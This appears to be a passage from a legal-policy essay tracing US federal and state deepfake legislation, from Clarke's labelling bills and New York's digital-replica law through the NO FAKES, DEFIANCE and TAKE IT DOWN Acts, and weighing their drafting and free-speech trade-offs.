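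EFF also called the definition of a deepfake overbroad, and a law review article by Schapiro (2020) is titled *Deep Fakes Accountability Act: Overbroad and Ineffective*. Courts would probably also have been concerned that the bill compelled speech, because it required ordinary people, many of them talking about politics, to put the government's message into their own work. The lenient *Zauderer* test for commercial disclosures would be unlikely to apply to their speech.

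Hany Farid judged that the sponsors of the 2019 bills had not thought enough about the technology or the consequences. That seems fair to Clarke's software clause but is less fair to her criminal provisions, which were more careful than much of the criticism implied.

### From watermark to provenance

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DEEPFAKES Accountability Act* (2023) replaced the earlier version's "digital watermark" with "technologies, such as content provenance technologies" that clearly identify a record as altered or wholly AI-generated. A watermark is a signal in the content itself, while provenance data is information attached to the file about how it was made. Because the bill named provenance technologies only as an example, a maker could probably still have used a watermark. The Attorney General would have set the technical rules, which could include embedded or linked metadata.

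The new wording was more flexible, but the objection about trolls still applied because the maker had to add the information. Videos with sound also needed a link, icon or similar signal that AI or similar technology had altered or produced them. The audio rules stayed the same, so Priya would still have needed her three notices.

The larger change was to the rules for companies. The 2021 section on software makers had set no penalty of its own. The 2023 version extended the duty to anyone who developed a relevant product for commercial purposes and let the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, enforce it. It also required online platforms to be able to insert provenance data and notices into deepfakes and to have a system for detecting them.

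This was a sensible response to the enforcement problem, because companies are easier to find than anonymous posters. But the platform rule had no minimum size, so it would have covered a small commercial site with a comment forum as well as Facebook. It also set no standard for how well the detection system had to work. David Doermann, who had run the Pentagon's research programme on detecting manipulated media, told the 2019 hearing that tools could detect the output of particular programs but that nobody had a general solution.

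The bill's official purpose changed too, from combating disinformation to protecting national security and helping victims. Clarke told ABC News that she wanted to "establish a baseline" for working out who meant harm.

### Sponsors and committees

Clarke lost support over time. LegiScan's *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2019) lists 29 sponsors for the first bill, all Democrats. In 2021 she introduced the second with 23 colleagues, all of whom had sponsored the first. In 2023 only one colleague joined her, Glenn Ivey, a Maryland Democrat.

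Each version went to three committees: Judiciary, Energy and Commerce, and Homeland Security. The 2019 bill reached a subcommittee of each by 28 June and went no further. BillTrack50's *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2021) dates the second version's last committee step to October 2021. The third lapsed when its Congress ended in January 2025.

The lack of Republican sponsors can't fully explain why the bill stalled, since Democrats controlled the House and its committees from 2019 to 2022. The bill's breadth may have contributed, because it involved many committees and gave many people a reason to object. But the fate of a much milder bill suggests breadth was not the whole problem.

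### The laws that only ordered research

The milder bill was the bipartisan Deepfake Report Act, which had passed the Senate in October 2019. As introduced, it would have required the Department of Homeland Security to report on deepfakes within 200 days of enactment and every 18 months after that, and to recommend any legal changes, according to WilmerHale's *Bipartisan Group of Legislators Unveils Bill to Address Threat of "Deepfake" Videos*. The version that passed, the U.S. Senate's *Deepfake Report Act of 2019* (2019), required yearly reports instead, dropped the legal recommendations, and made public hearings optional.

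Its definition was in some ways broader than Clarke's. A "digital content forgery" was any use of emerging technology to fabricate or manipulate audio, visual or text content with intent to mislead. WilmerHale noted that the definition had no exception for parody. The same omission in Clarke's bill would have put comedians at risk of penalties, but here it only affected what officials would write about.

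Yet the Senate bill also died in the House. LegiScan's *Deepfake Report Act of 2019* (2019) shows that it went to the House Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Commerce on 29 October. That subcommittee had held Clarke's bill since June and, according to BillTrack50, the Senate bill's House companion since July. The subcommittee advanced none of the three bills.

Congress enacted most of what the Deepfake Report Act's sponsors wanted through the annual defence authorization act. This very large bill sets military policy, and members regard it as essential, so smaller proposals often become law as part of it. The act for 2021 required Homeland Security to report on digital content forgeries every year for five years, using almost the same definition as the Deepfake Report Act. It also required the Defense Department to study online deception of service members and their families, including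 through deepfakes.

The defence act for 2020 had already required the Director of National Intelligence to report on foreign governments' use of deepfakes and to notify Congress of foreign deepfake operations aimed at US elections. It also authorised a competition with up to $5 million in prizes for detection tools.

The only standalone research law was the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks (IOGAN) Act of December 2020, named for the paired-network technique that had worried Chesney and Citron. It directed the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated media and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to support work on measurements and standards. Both agencies also had to report to Congress on whether they could work with companies on detection.

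## Bills on digital replicas of performers, from New York to Congress

Clarke's bill treated deepfakes as a kind of deception, so its main remedy was to tell viewers what was fake. Performers wanted control over their likenesses even when viewers knew a copy was fake. They asked legislators for a property right that would require anyone using a computer-made copy of an actor or singer to get permission.

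The bills on digital replicas started from the right of publicity, a state-law right to control commercial uses of one's name, voice or likeness. It mainly covers advertising and merchandise. It normally doesn't cover a film or song about a real person, because the First Amendment protects such works even when they are sold. A digital replica, meaning a computer-made likeness realistic enough to pass for the real person, is harder to classify. A studio that puts a dead actor into a new film is making art, but it is also getting a performance without hiring the performer.

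### New York's 2018 bill

For more than a century New York has barred advertisers from using a living person's name or picture without written consent, but heirs had no such right until 2020. Legislators tried to create one almost every year. In *New York Once Again Floats Right of Publicity Law*, the law professor Jennifer Rothman (2017) thought that year's attempt had a better chance because media companies were more willing to compromise if they got an explicit exemption for news and expressive works.

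The bill was A.8155, which Assembly member Joseph Morelle introduced in May 2017. It stalled that year, and on 5 June 2018 its sponsors replaced the whole text. The new version, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2017), would have given everyone a right of publicity that lasted until forty years after death. It would also have required consent to use a digital replica of a living or dead person in any of these settings:

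- a fictional role in a scripted work or a live play
- a performance of a musical work
- an audiovisual work showing an athlete playing their sport.

The person using the replica had to intend to give the clear impression that the real person was performing, and had to succeed in giving it. The bill exempted parody, satire, commentary, criticism, trivial uses and works of political or public interest. A separate clause banned unauthorized replicas in any "pornographic" audiovisual work, with none of those exemptions. The clause did not define "pornographic".

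### The fight over the bill

SAG-AFTRA, the union for film and television performers, led the campaign for the bill. Its members make their living from their faces and voices, and the union feared that producers would soon be able to create new performances by them, or by their dead colleagues, without consent or pay. It also wanted a remedy for actresses whose faces appeared in fake sex videos.

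Disney and the Motion Picture Association of America, which represents the large studios, opposed the bill. The studios make films about real people and events, and they didn't want to have to get permission from the subjects or their heirs.

The New York State Broadcasters Association warned in its *Memo in Opposition to Right of Publicity Bill* (2018) that the estates of Kim Jong-un or Vladimir Putin could one day register in New York and threaten the state's television stations. This was a fair reading of the bill, which did not require the dead person to have lived in the state.

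The broadcasters also argued that every song on the radio would need the singer's written consent. The bill defined a digital replica as any "computer-generated or electronic reproduction" that realistically depicts a person's voice. An ordinary recording arguably fits that definition, and it certainly gives the impression that the singer is performing. A clause protecting copyright owners who license their recordings would probably have prevented the worst results. The broadcasters' claim that television biographies would be banned was weaker, because the bill exempted documentaries and similar works "regardless of the degree of fictionalization".

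The Media Coalition, which represents publishers, booksellers, librarians and film and game companies, was more worried about what a lawsuit costs even when the defendant wins. Its *Memo in Opposition to New York Assembly Bill A08155-b* described a soldier who believed that the main character of *The Hurt Locker* was based on him and sued the film's producer, its screenwriter and the magazine behind the original story. A court dismissed his claim, but only after four years of expensive litigation. The case shows why a film-maker might take little comfort from an exemption that only a judge can confirm. It doesn't show that the bill would have caused more lawsuits, because the soldier sued without relying on it. The coalition asked for one broad exception for all non-commercial uses, or else a much narrower bill.

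In *New York Right of Publicity Bill Resurrected Again*, Rothman (2018) warned that the bill could hurt performers because it made a living person's identity "freely transferable" property. An actor could sign it away to a manager, or lose it to a creditor or a former spouse. The sponsors saw this danger for children and barred parents from selling their children's rights, but they gave adults no such protection. Rothman also thought the ban on "pornographic" replicas was unconstitutionally vague and could threaten ordinary films with sex scenes. She advised the legislature to write separate, narrower statutes for dead celebrities and for digital actors.

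According to LegiScan's *NY A08155*, the Assembly passed the bill by 131 votes to 9 on 18 June 2018 and sent it to the Senate, which referred it to the Rules Committee the same day. The Media Coalition recorded that the legislature adjourned three days later without a Senate vote.

The Senate had three days to consider a text that was less than three weeks old. It also had a Republican majority, while all the bill's listed sponsors were Democrats, but the Assembly vote suggests that party mattered less than the lack of time. The opponents' memos may well have helped stop the bill too.

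### What New York enacted in 2020

Democrats won the state Senate in November 2018. On 30 November 2020, the governor signed a new bill, S5959-D. Its Assembly version, *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2019), added two sections to the Civil Rights Law. Section 50-f created rights for the dead, including a right over digital replicas of performers. Section 52-c let people sue over fake sexual depictions of themselves.

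| | A.8155-B (2018) | The 2020 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Everyone, living or dead, wherever they lived | Against replicas: dead performers whose home was New York. Against sexual depictions: anyone depicted |
| Replica uses covered | Fictional roles, musical performances, athletes at play | Fictional roles in scripted audiovisual works, live musical performances |
| Exceptions for replicas | Parody, satire, commentary, criticism, works of public interest, trivial uses | Much the same, plus biographical works and most portrayals of performers as themselves |
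| Disclaimer | No special effect | Defeats a replica claim, but is no defence for a sexual depiction |
| Sexual depictions | Undefined "pornographic" works, with no exceptions | Defined nudity and sexual conduct, with exceptions for legal proceedings and matters of public concern |

Suppose a studio uses a digital replica of Ines, a film actor from Brooklyn, to play a detective in a thriller without her consent. Under the 2018 bill, she could have sued. She cannot sue under Section 50-f because it covers only performers who have died. If she died, her heirs could sue over a later thriller if they had first registered their claim with the state and could show that the public was likely to think they had authorized the film. The studio could defeat the claim by stating in the credits, and in any advertisement showing the replica, that the heirs had not authorized it.

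A line in the credits can defeat this right, so it is of little use to an estate that wants to stop the film. The section also protected only people who died on or after its effective date, which New York Civil Rights Law's *Right of Publicity* (2020) gives as 29 May 2021.

Several changes in the 2020 law directly answered the objections of 2018. The home-state requirement addressed the objection about foreign dictators. The new definition of a digital replica covered only a newly created performance that the person never gave. It excluded remastered recordings and sound-alikes, which addressed radio stations' concerns about their music libraries. Broadcasters had also asked for notice before anyone could sue them, and the law made a station that ran an offending advertisement liable only if it had "actual knowledge by prior notification". The law also replaced the word "pornographic" with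 terms from the state's penal code to describe sexual depictions.

Other objections disappeared because the law covered less. It did not stop creditors from taking the rights to living actors' identities, but it created no new transferable right for them to take. It no longer covered athletes, which removed the worry about sports films. Because it left the old privacy sections unchanged, it also preserved the century of court decisions that the Media Coalition wanted to keep. But the coalition did not get its single broad exception, and film-makers still had to work from a list of specific ones.

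The opposite rules on disclaimers are the best piece of drafting in the law. A disclaimer can correct a false impression that an actor's family approved a film, but it can't undo the humiliation of a fake sex video, which is why Citron objected to relying on labels. Section 52-c was also easier for victims to use than Sasse's bill would have been, because the person who published the video was liable if they should have known that the victim had not consented.

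Some people were soon dissatisfied with the narrow coverage of replicas. BillTrack50 lists a later New York bill, A8882, on the digital likenesses of dead performers. Its companion bill passed in December 2025.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee shows that a broad law can pass quickly if the local industry is united behind it. Governor Bill Lee proposed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act in January 2024, with the support of Nashville's music business. Both chambers passed it unanimously, Lee signed it in March, and it took effect on 1 July.

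The act added voices to a 1984 statute that already protected names, photographs and likenesses. It protects both the living and the dead. A "voice" includes any sound that listeners can readily identify with a particular person, even if it is a simulation. The definition doesn't require AI, so it could also cover a human impressionist's imitation. Someone who publishes a person's voice or likeness is liable if they know the person did not authorize it. A company is liable for offering a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's likeness or voice without authorization. Record labels can sue on behalf of their artists.

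Critics of New York's bill would have objected to much of this act. It lists exceptions for news, parody, biography and similar uses, but they apply only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment". That condition is nearly as circular as the First Amendment clause in Sasse's bill, and it gives satirists little more guidance.

There is little sign so far that anyone has used the act's new provisions in court. Record labels may be citing the act in private letters to websites, but few such letters become public. The act's clearest influence has been on other legislators. The Nashville Songwriters Association International says the leading federal bill "emulates" it.

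State laws also have limited reach against platforms. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the intellectual property exception to Section 230 includes state publicity rights. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, has held that it does not, while the Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania, has held that it does. New York's 2020 law did not address the question. Congress could settle it, which gave performers and labels a good reason to want a federal right.

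### The No AI FRAUD Act and four versions of NO FAKES

In 2023 "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI copies of Drake's and The Weeknd's voices, drew hundreds of thousands of listens before streaming services removed it. That October a group of senators released a draft of the NO FAKES Act, short for Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe.

Representatives María Salazar and Madeleine Dean introduced a broader House bill, the No AI FRAUD Act, in January 2024. It would have given everyone a property right in their likeness and voice. Its definition of a "digital depiction" included any digitally made or altered imitation or approximation of a person, realistic or not. EFF pointed out that this could cover family photographs, political cartoons and recordings of public events. Defendants could have raised the First Amendment, but a court would have had to weigh the public's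 interest in the work against the owner's property interest. The bill died in committee, and Salazar and Dean now sponsor the House version of NO FAKES.

Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* counts four versions of that bill: the 2023 draft and bills introduced in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The sponsors added most of its provisions after the first draft. The 2024 bill included a procedure for removing replicas from platforms and a clause overriding some state laws. In 2025 the sponsors added a duty to keep removed copies from reappearing, and subpoenas to identify anonymous posters. The version of 20 May 2026 let users contest removals and exempted the non-commercial work of libraries and universities.

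The current text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person. Everyone, famous or not, has the right to authorize replicas of themselves. The right lasts for ten years after death, and heirs who keep using the likeness can renew it for up to seventy years in total.

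The bill avoids the problem that Rothman found in New York by barring living people from transferring the right and limiting licences to ten years. In June the Senate Judiciary Committee added a provision that stops creditors from taking the right through bankruptcy or a court order.

The committee's changes would also let heirs register if the person had died ten or more years before the law passed, provided that the likeness was in recent authorized use. Continued sales of a film would be enough. Peter Cushing, whom the makers of *Rogue One* recreated in 2016, died in 1994, so his heirs could in principle control replicas of him until 2064.

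### What a platform has to know

The sponsors' summary in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, says platforms are liable if they know that a replica is unauthorized. Under the bill's text, however, a site that hosts users' uploads becomes liable only after its registered agent has received a formal complaint or a court order, or if the site has deliberately avoided receiving one. An employee's suspicion that a video is fake does not make the site liable.

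Suppose a fan posts a video in which Ines's digital double plays the detective. The steps would be:

1. Ines sends the site a signed notice identifying the video. She must state her good-faith belief that it is an unauthorized replica and that no exception applies.
2. To be safe from liability, the site removes the video as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. A site built around users' uploads must also remove later copies that match its "digital fingerprint".
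3. The fan can send a counter-notice, which needs a physical signature witnessed by a notary and a statement under penalty of perjury.
4. The site may then restore the video after at least 14 days, but it doesn't have to. If Ines sues, it must take the video down again.

Individuals and companies that are not online services are liable only if they actually know the replica is unauthorized or deliberately avoid knowing. This protects people who share a clip they believe is real. It does little to protect the fan, who made the video and knows that Ines never agreed to it. The bill does not require an intent to deceive or harm, and a "made with AI" label is no defence. If Ines won, the fan would owe her at least $5,000.

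A platform that had made a good-faith effort to comply would owe at least $25,000 for each work. A platform that had made no such effort would owe $5,000 for each copy or display, up to $750,000 per work. It would reach that limit after 150 copies or displays.

In *NO FAKES, Real Censorship*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, David Inserra (2026) argues that such penalties would make platforms comply with almost every notice. He cites an industry estimate that roughly 1,300 uploads could expose one service to more than $1 billion in penalties. The estimate assumes the maximum of $750,000 per upload, which applies only to a service that made no good-faith effort. At $25,000 per work, 1,300 uploads would cost $32.5 million.

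Platforms still have plenty of reason to delete material before checking a complaint. Inserra has good evidence from copyright law, which uses a similar notice system. Studies' estimates of the share of false or improper complaints under that system range from 5% to 70%. The bill does penalize knowingly false notices, at $25,000 or more each, and it counts a notice as knowingly false if the sender didn't consider the exceptions in good faith. But someone has to find the time and money to sue before the penalty can apply.

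A gap in the bill also makes over-removal more likely. A platform that reasonably but wrongly believes a video isn't a digital replica owes only actual damages. That limit doesn't cover a reasonable but wrong belief that the video is a parody. A moderator who thinks a realistic clip is probably lawful satire therefore has more reason to remove it than one who thinks it is probably genuine footage.

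EFF objected in 2025 that the new duties would force platforms to filter speech and unmask users on little more than the complainant's word. The 2026 text supports the objection about unmasking, because a court clerk must issue a subpoena for a user's identity if the paperwork is in order, and no judge weighs the user's interest in staying anonymous.

The filtering complaint is weaker. The fingerprint has to identify one specific piece of material, and the bill creates no general duty to monitor. The bill covers only matching copies that users upload after the notice, although Inserra writes that platforms must find all current and future content containing the replica. A user might evade the filter by re-editing the clip, which is bad for Ines, though the same gap helps people who want to comment on the clip in a new video.

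Inserra also overstates the rule on software when he says that anyone in an old photograph could get a hypothetical photo-animation tool shut down. The bill covers tools that are designed or marketed to make unauthorized replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", or that have little other commercial use. A general photo animator would normally fall outside the bill, but a voice cloner sold as a way to imitate Drake would be covered.

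### A closed list of exceptions

NO FAKES exempts several uses of a replica:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage to which the replica is relevant
- documentaries and historical or biographical works, even if partly fictional, unless they give the false impression that the person really took part
- commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody
- fleeting or negligible uses
- advertisements for any of these works, if the replica is relevant to them.

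None of these exceptions covers sexually explicit replicas. The list is much more useful to a film-maker than Tennessee's circular exception or the bare reference to the First Amendment in Sasse's bill. A studio planning a film about a dead president can read it and be fairly confident about whether the film is exempt.

Because the list of exceptions is closed, it can leave out uses that seem harmless. Suppose a woman makes a clip of a dead singer performing "Happy Birthday" for her sister and posts it publicly. She isn't criticizing, parodying or reporting on anyone, so no exception obviously fits. She could still argue that the First Amendment protects her, but she would have to do so in federal court.

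Inserra adds that even the bill's exceptions have limits the First Amendment does not impose. To qualify, satire must be "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest", so an offended politician can argue that a hostile clip is neither. FIRE shares the wider concern that the bill restricts speech well beyond unprotected categories such as fraud and defamation.

The sponsors reply that they wrote the exceptions around recognized First Amendment protections and added the counter-notice to protect speech. Their strongest evidence is that Disney and the studios' association, which opposed New York's 2018 bill, now endorse NO FAKES, as do the National Association of Broadcasters, YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI. Those companies have lawyers who can read a list of exceptions and staff who can answer notices. Their support is good evidence that the bill works for professional media and large platforms,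 but weaker evidence that it works for the woman with the birthday clip, who would need to find a notary.

### The advertisement about Becca Balint

Before the committee met in June 2026, someone had made an AI advertisement attacking Becca Balint, a Vermont representative who co-sponsors the House bill. According to Inserra, Senator Peter Welch, also of Vermont, said at the meeting that NO FAKES was needed to stop such things because the advertisement "was not satire". Inserra took this as proof that politicians wanted the law to suppress criticism of themselves.

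Welch's argument omits part of the exception, which protects bona fide commentary and criticism as well as satire. An attack on a politician's record is normally criticism, even if it isn't funny. But a realistic video that invents a politician's words may mislead voters without telling them anything true about her, and a court could reasonably decide that it is not "bona fide" criticism. The bill's text does not settle the case, which supports Inserra's complaint about vagueness more than his claim that the bill would plainly ban the advertisement.

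The timetable may matter more than the definition. Suppose a candidate's opponent posts an attack video ten days before an election, and the candidate sends a takedown notice. If the platform removes the video and follows the procedure, it cannot restore the video until at least 14 days after receiving a counter-notice, when the election is over. The opponent might later prove that the video was lawful, and even win damages for a false notice, but too late for voters to see it before they voted. A separate fast track for election material would have helped, but the sponsors did not include one.

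### Which state laws would survive

The sponsors say the bill would preempt future state laws on digital replicas. It would override state claims over replicas in expressive works such as films and songs, but with large exceptions. State laws that existed on 2 January 2025 would remain in force, as would state statutes of any date on sexually explicit or election-related replicas.

New York's 2020 law and Tennessee's ELVIS Act would therefore remain in force, but states that had not yet acted could no longer create their own general right over replicas in films. The bill might partly override New York's later revision, because that revision came after the cut-off date. A studio would still have to check Tennessee law before releasing a film there.

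This compromise makes political sense because film companies wanted one national rule, while states with strong laws wanted to keep them. Two of the Senate sponsors, Marsha Blackburn and Bill Hagerty, represent Tennessee, one of those states.

### The Senate vote that did not happen

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that three Republicans, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, raised First Amendment concerns, while Alex Padilla, a Democrat, raised concerns about the burden on platforms. According to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*, the senators with speech concerns thought they could resolve them before the full Senate voted.

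The committee's rewrite made some sensible changes. It stopped counting material that players create inside video games as user uploads, so a game would be less likely to take on the duties of an upload site. It also protected people whose replica resembles a stranger by coincidence, as long as the stranger is not publicly known or the stranger's likeness has no commercial value. But it kept the "bona fide" and "public interest" wording, the notary requirement and the 14-day wait.

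On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Cruz blocked it. He asked whether the bill might cover the AI images that President Trump posts or satire from The Onion, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Blackburn answered that the bill was aimed at scams that would be illegal offline. Her co-sponsor Chris Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is" and pointed to its hearings and committee work.

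Cruz had voted for the bill in June, so his objection was about more than the text. He and Blackburn had been fighting for more than a year over whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI, and negotiators had failed to fit NO FAKES into a larger deal on that question and children's online safety. Still, the wording gave him a respectable reason to object. His objection left the bill on the Senate's calendar, where it could still get an ordinary vote if the leadership found time for one before this Congress ends in January 2027.

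## Laws against fake sexual images

In 2025 Congress passed a law on fake sexual images, though it has not passed one on replicas of performers. Only two House members voted against the 2025 law. By then, almost every state had at least one deepfake law, according to Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims*.

These bills faced fewer obstacles than most. Victims could describe harm that had already happened, and some who testified to Congress were minors. Few lawful businesses had anything to lose. Drafters could borrow from existing laws on real intimate images and could ask whether the person shown had consented, which is usually easier to settle than whether a video is misleading.

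### Virginia and California in 2019

In 2014 Virginia made it a crime to spread nude images of another person. In 2019 its legislature added a sentence defining "another person" to include someone whose picture the maker had used to create or alter an image, if the maker meant to depict an actual person and viewers could recognize them by their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature. Later that year Delfino wrote that no state had criminalized pornographic deepfakes, apparently overlooking this change.

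The amendment changed nothing else about the crime. A prosecutor must prove that the defendant spread or sold the image maliciously, with intent to coerce, harass or intimidate, and that he knew or had reason to know he had no permission. The maximum is a year in jail and a $2,500 fine. A man who posts a fake nude picture of a colleague to amuse his friends has a decent defence in Virginia, because he can argue that he never meant her to see it.

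California's AB 602, which the performers' union SAG-AFTRA backed, let victims sue instead. Someone who made and shared a fake sexual image was liable if they knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person shown did not consent. Someone who only passed it on was liable only if they actually knew. Mei could therefore sue her colleague whatever his motive. As enacted, the law let her claim between $1,500 and $30,000 without proving a financial loss, or up to $150,000 if he had acted with malice. A disclaimer was no defence, and New York adopted the same rule the next year. AB 602 exempted matters of legitimate public concern and works of political or newsworthy value, but a victim's fame did not by itself make an image newsworthy.

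Both laws require an identifiable person, intimate content, a lack of consent and a specified mental state. Each requirement protects people who have done nothing wrong. An artist who generates an imaginary nude has depicted nobody identifiable, and a satirist who fakes a politician's speech has shown nothing intimate. Clarke's labelling bill, by contrast, had to rely on a vague list of social harms to separate harmful deepfakes from harmless ones.

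### From the ENOUGH Act to the DEFIANCE Act

In November 2017, shortly before Motherboard's first article on deepfakes, Senator Kamala Harris introduced the Ending Nonconsensual Online User Graphic Harassment (ENOUGH) Act. It would have made distributing an intimate image a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The defendant would have had to know, or recklessly disregard, that the person shown had not consented, that she reasonably expected the image to stay private, and that distributing it could harm her.

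The privacy condition would have ruled out most deepfakes, just as it did in many state revenge porn laws.

The ENOUGH Act died in committee. The House passed a successor, the SHIELD Act, in 2021 as part of a bill renewing the Violence Against Women Act. The final version, in 2022, replaced the proposed crime with a federal right to sue over intimate images shared without consent. It is unsettled whether that right covers forgeries, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*. The Senate passed the SHIELD Act as a separate bill in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

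In January 2024, days after fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X, Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced the Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits (DEFIANCE) Act to close the gap in the right to sue. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), Senator Cynthia Lummis objected in June that the bill was too broad and that platforms making good-faith efforts to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits. The Senate passed the bill in July, but it expired in the House.

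The Senate passed a new version on 13 January 2026. It would let victims sue anyone who knowingly made a sexually explicit deepfake of them, shared it, requested and received it, or held it intending to share it. The defendant must have known, or recklessly ignored, that the victim did not consent. Victims could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, or they could instead claim their actual losses and the defendant's profits. They would have ten years to sue.

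Lummis's worry seems overstated for ordinary platforms, because Section 230 would still block most claims over what users post. That protection is much less certain when a company's own software makes the image. Beck describes X users asking Grok, the company's chatbot, for sexual images of women who had posted ordinary photographs.

As of 2 December 2026, the bill was still at the House desk without a vote. Paris Hilton had gone to the Capitol two weeks earlier to ask for one. Hilton said more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). The bill will expire in January if the House does not act.

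Its House sponsor, the New York Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, said the bill is frozen because her name is on it, according to DeFrank's *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (2026). Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relays a report that Republican leaders held the bill back to deny her a success before a possible run for president.

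Ocasio-Cortez is an interested party and the other account is second-hand, but it is hard to find a better explanation in the bill's text. Semblen found no member of Congress on record against the bill and only eight in favour. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group that often opposes speech restrictions, endorsed the 2024 version, and Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* urges the House to pass the current version.

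### The crimes in the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had more success with a criminal bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which they introduced in June 2024. Its best-known advocate was Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a classmate used AI to make explicit images of her. According to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Senator Cory Booker briefly held up the bill over its vague language and broad penalties, then negotiated a few modest changes. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, too late for the House to act, and again in February 2025. The House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2. Melania Trump had campaigned for the bill, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

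The act covers both real images and "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an intimate image, made or altered by technological means, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one. For a forgery of an adult, a prosecutor must prove that:

- the defendant knowingly published it online
- the person shown is identifiable and did not consent
- she had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting
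- the image is not a matter of public concern
- the defendant intended to harm her, or publication did harm her.

Harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. Mei's colleague would be guilty if the picture distressed her, even though he only wanted to amuse his friends. He might not have been guilty under Sasse's bill or Virginia's law.

When the image shows a minor, the prosecutor need not prove a lack of consent, actual harm or the absence of public concern, but must prove that the defendant meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. This mainly helps prosecutors in cases involving nude images that do not meet the legal definition of child pornography, which federal law already punished much more heavily.

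Publishing an image of an adult carries a maximum of two years in prison, and publishing an image of a minor carries a maximum of three. Threatening to publish is also a crime, with a maximum of 18 months if the threat involves a forged image of an adult. The Congressional Research Service counts seven offences in all, according to Hoodline's *Columbus man first to fall under new Take It Down law* (2026).

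| | What the defendant must have done | What he must have known or intended | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2019 | Spread or sold the image | Malice and intent to coerce, harass or intimidate | Up to a year in jail |
| AB 602, 2019 | Made and shared it, or shared it | Maker: should have known there was no consent. Others: knew | Civil damages |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, adult forgeries | Published it online | Knew he was publishing it. Intent to harm is unnecessary if harm results | Up to two years in prison |
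| DEFIANCE Act, not enacted | Made, shared or solicited it, or held it to share | Knew or recklessly ignored that there was no consent | Civil damages |

One gap in the TAKE IT DOWN Act is its exemption for people who publish forgeries of themselves. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, the victims' group that Mary Anne Franks led, warned that such an exemption could protect someone who publishes an image of himself with another person. If Mei's colleague had also put himself in the fake, he could have tried this defence. A court might reject it, since Congress plainly did not mean to protect him, but the sponsors could have ruled it out with a few more words.

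It is also unclear whether the definition still covers the picture if he stamps "FAKE" across it. The image as a whole must be indistinguishable from a real one, and he could argue that the stamp makes it distinguishable. AB 602 and the DEFIANCE Act avoid this argument by stating that a label makes no difference.

Delfino points out that a face-swap video shows two people, the one whose face the maker added and the one whose body he used. The act does little for the second person. A pornographic performer might be identifiable from a birthmark, but she has usually exposed her body voluntarily in a commercial setting, in which case publishing the fake is not a crime against her under the act.

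### Removal within 48 hours

Prosecuting someone doesn't take an image off the internet. Akerley (2021), in *Let's Talk About (Fake) Sex Baby*, argued that distribution does the real damage, so the law should hold online services responsible for it. Akerley's main example was Noelle Martin, an Australian who found fake pornography of herself when she was a teenage student. When she asked one site to take down a photograph, its operator demanded nude pictures in return.

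Congress adopted a limited version of this idea. The act's removal duty covers websites and apps that mainly host what users post, as well as sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. The act exempts email and broadband providers. Messaging and gaming services are probably covered, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, though it is unclear how broadly the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) will read the definition.

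To get the picture removed, Mei must send the site a signed request with enough information to find it, her contact details and a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it was published without her consent. Playboy's web page *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* lists exactly these four requirements. The site then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of.

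If the site ignores Mei's request, she can't sue it under the act, but she can complain to the FTC, which treats a failure to remove an image as a breach of one of its own rules. The penalty is up to $53,088 per violation, according to ComplexDiscovery's *FTC Sets May 19 Enforcement Clock for the Take It Down Act* (2026). If each ignored request counts as one violation, a site that ignored a hundred could owe about $5.3 million.

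### The first prosecutions

On 7 April 2026 James Strahler, an Ohio man, became the first person convicted under the act. He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He made videos that appeared to show one of the women having sex with her father and sent the videos to her co-workers. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone.

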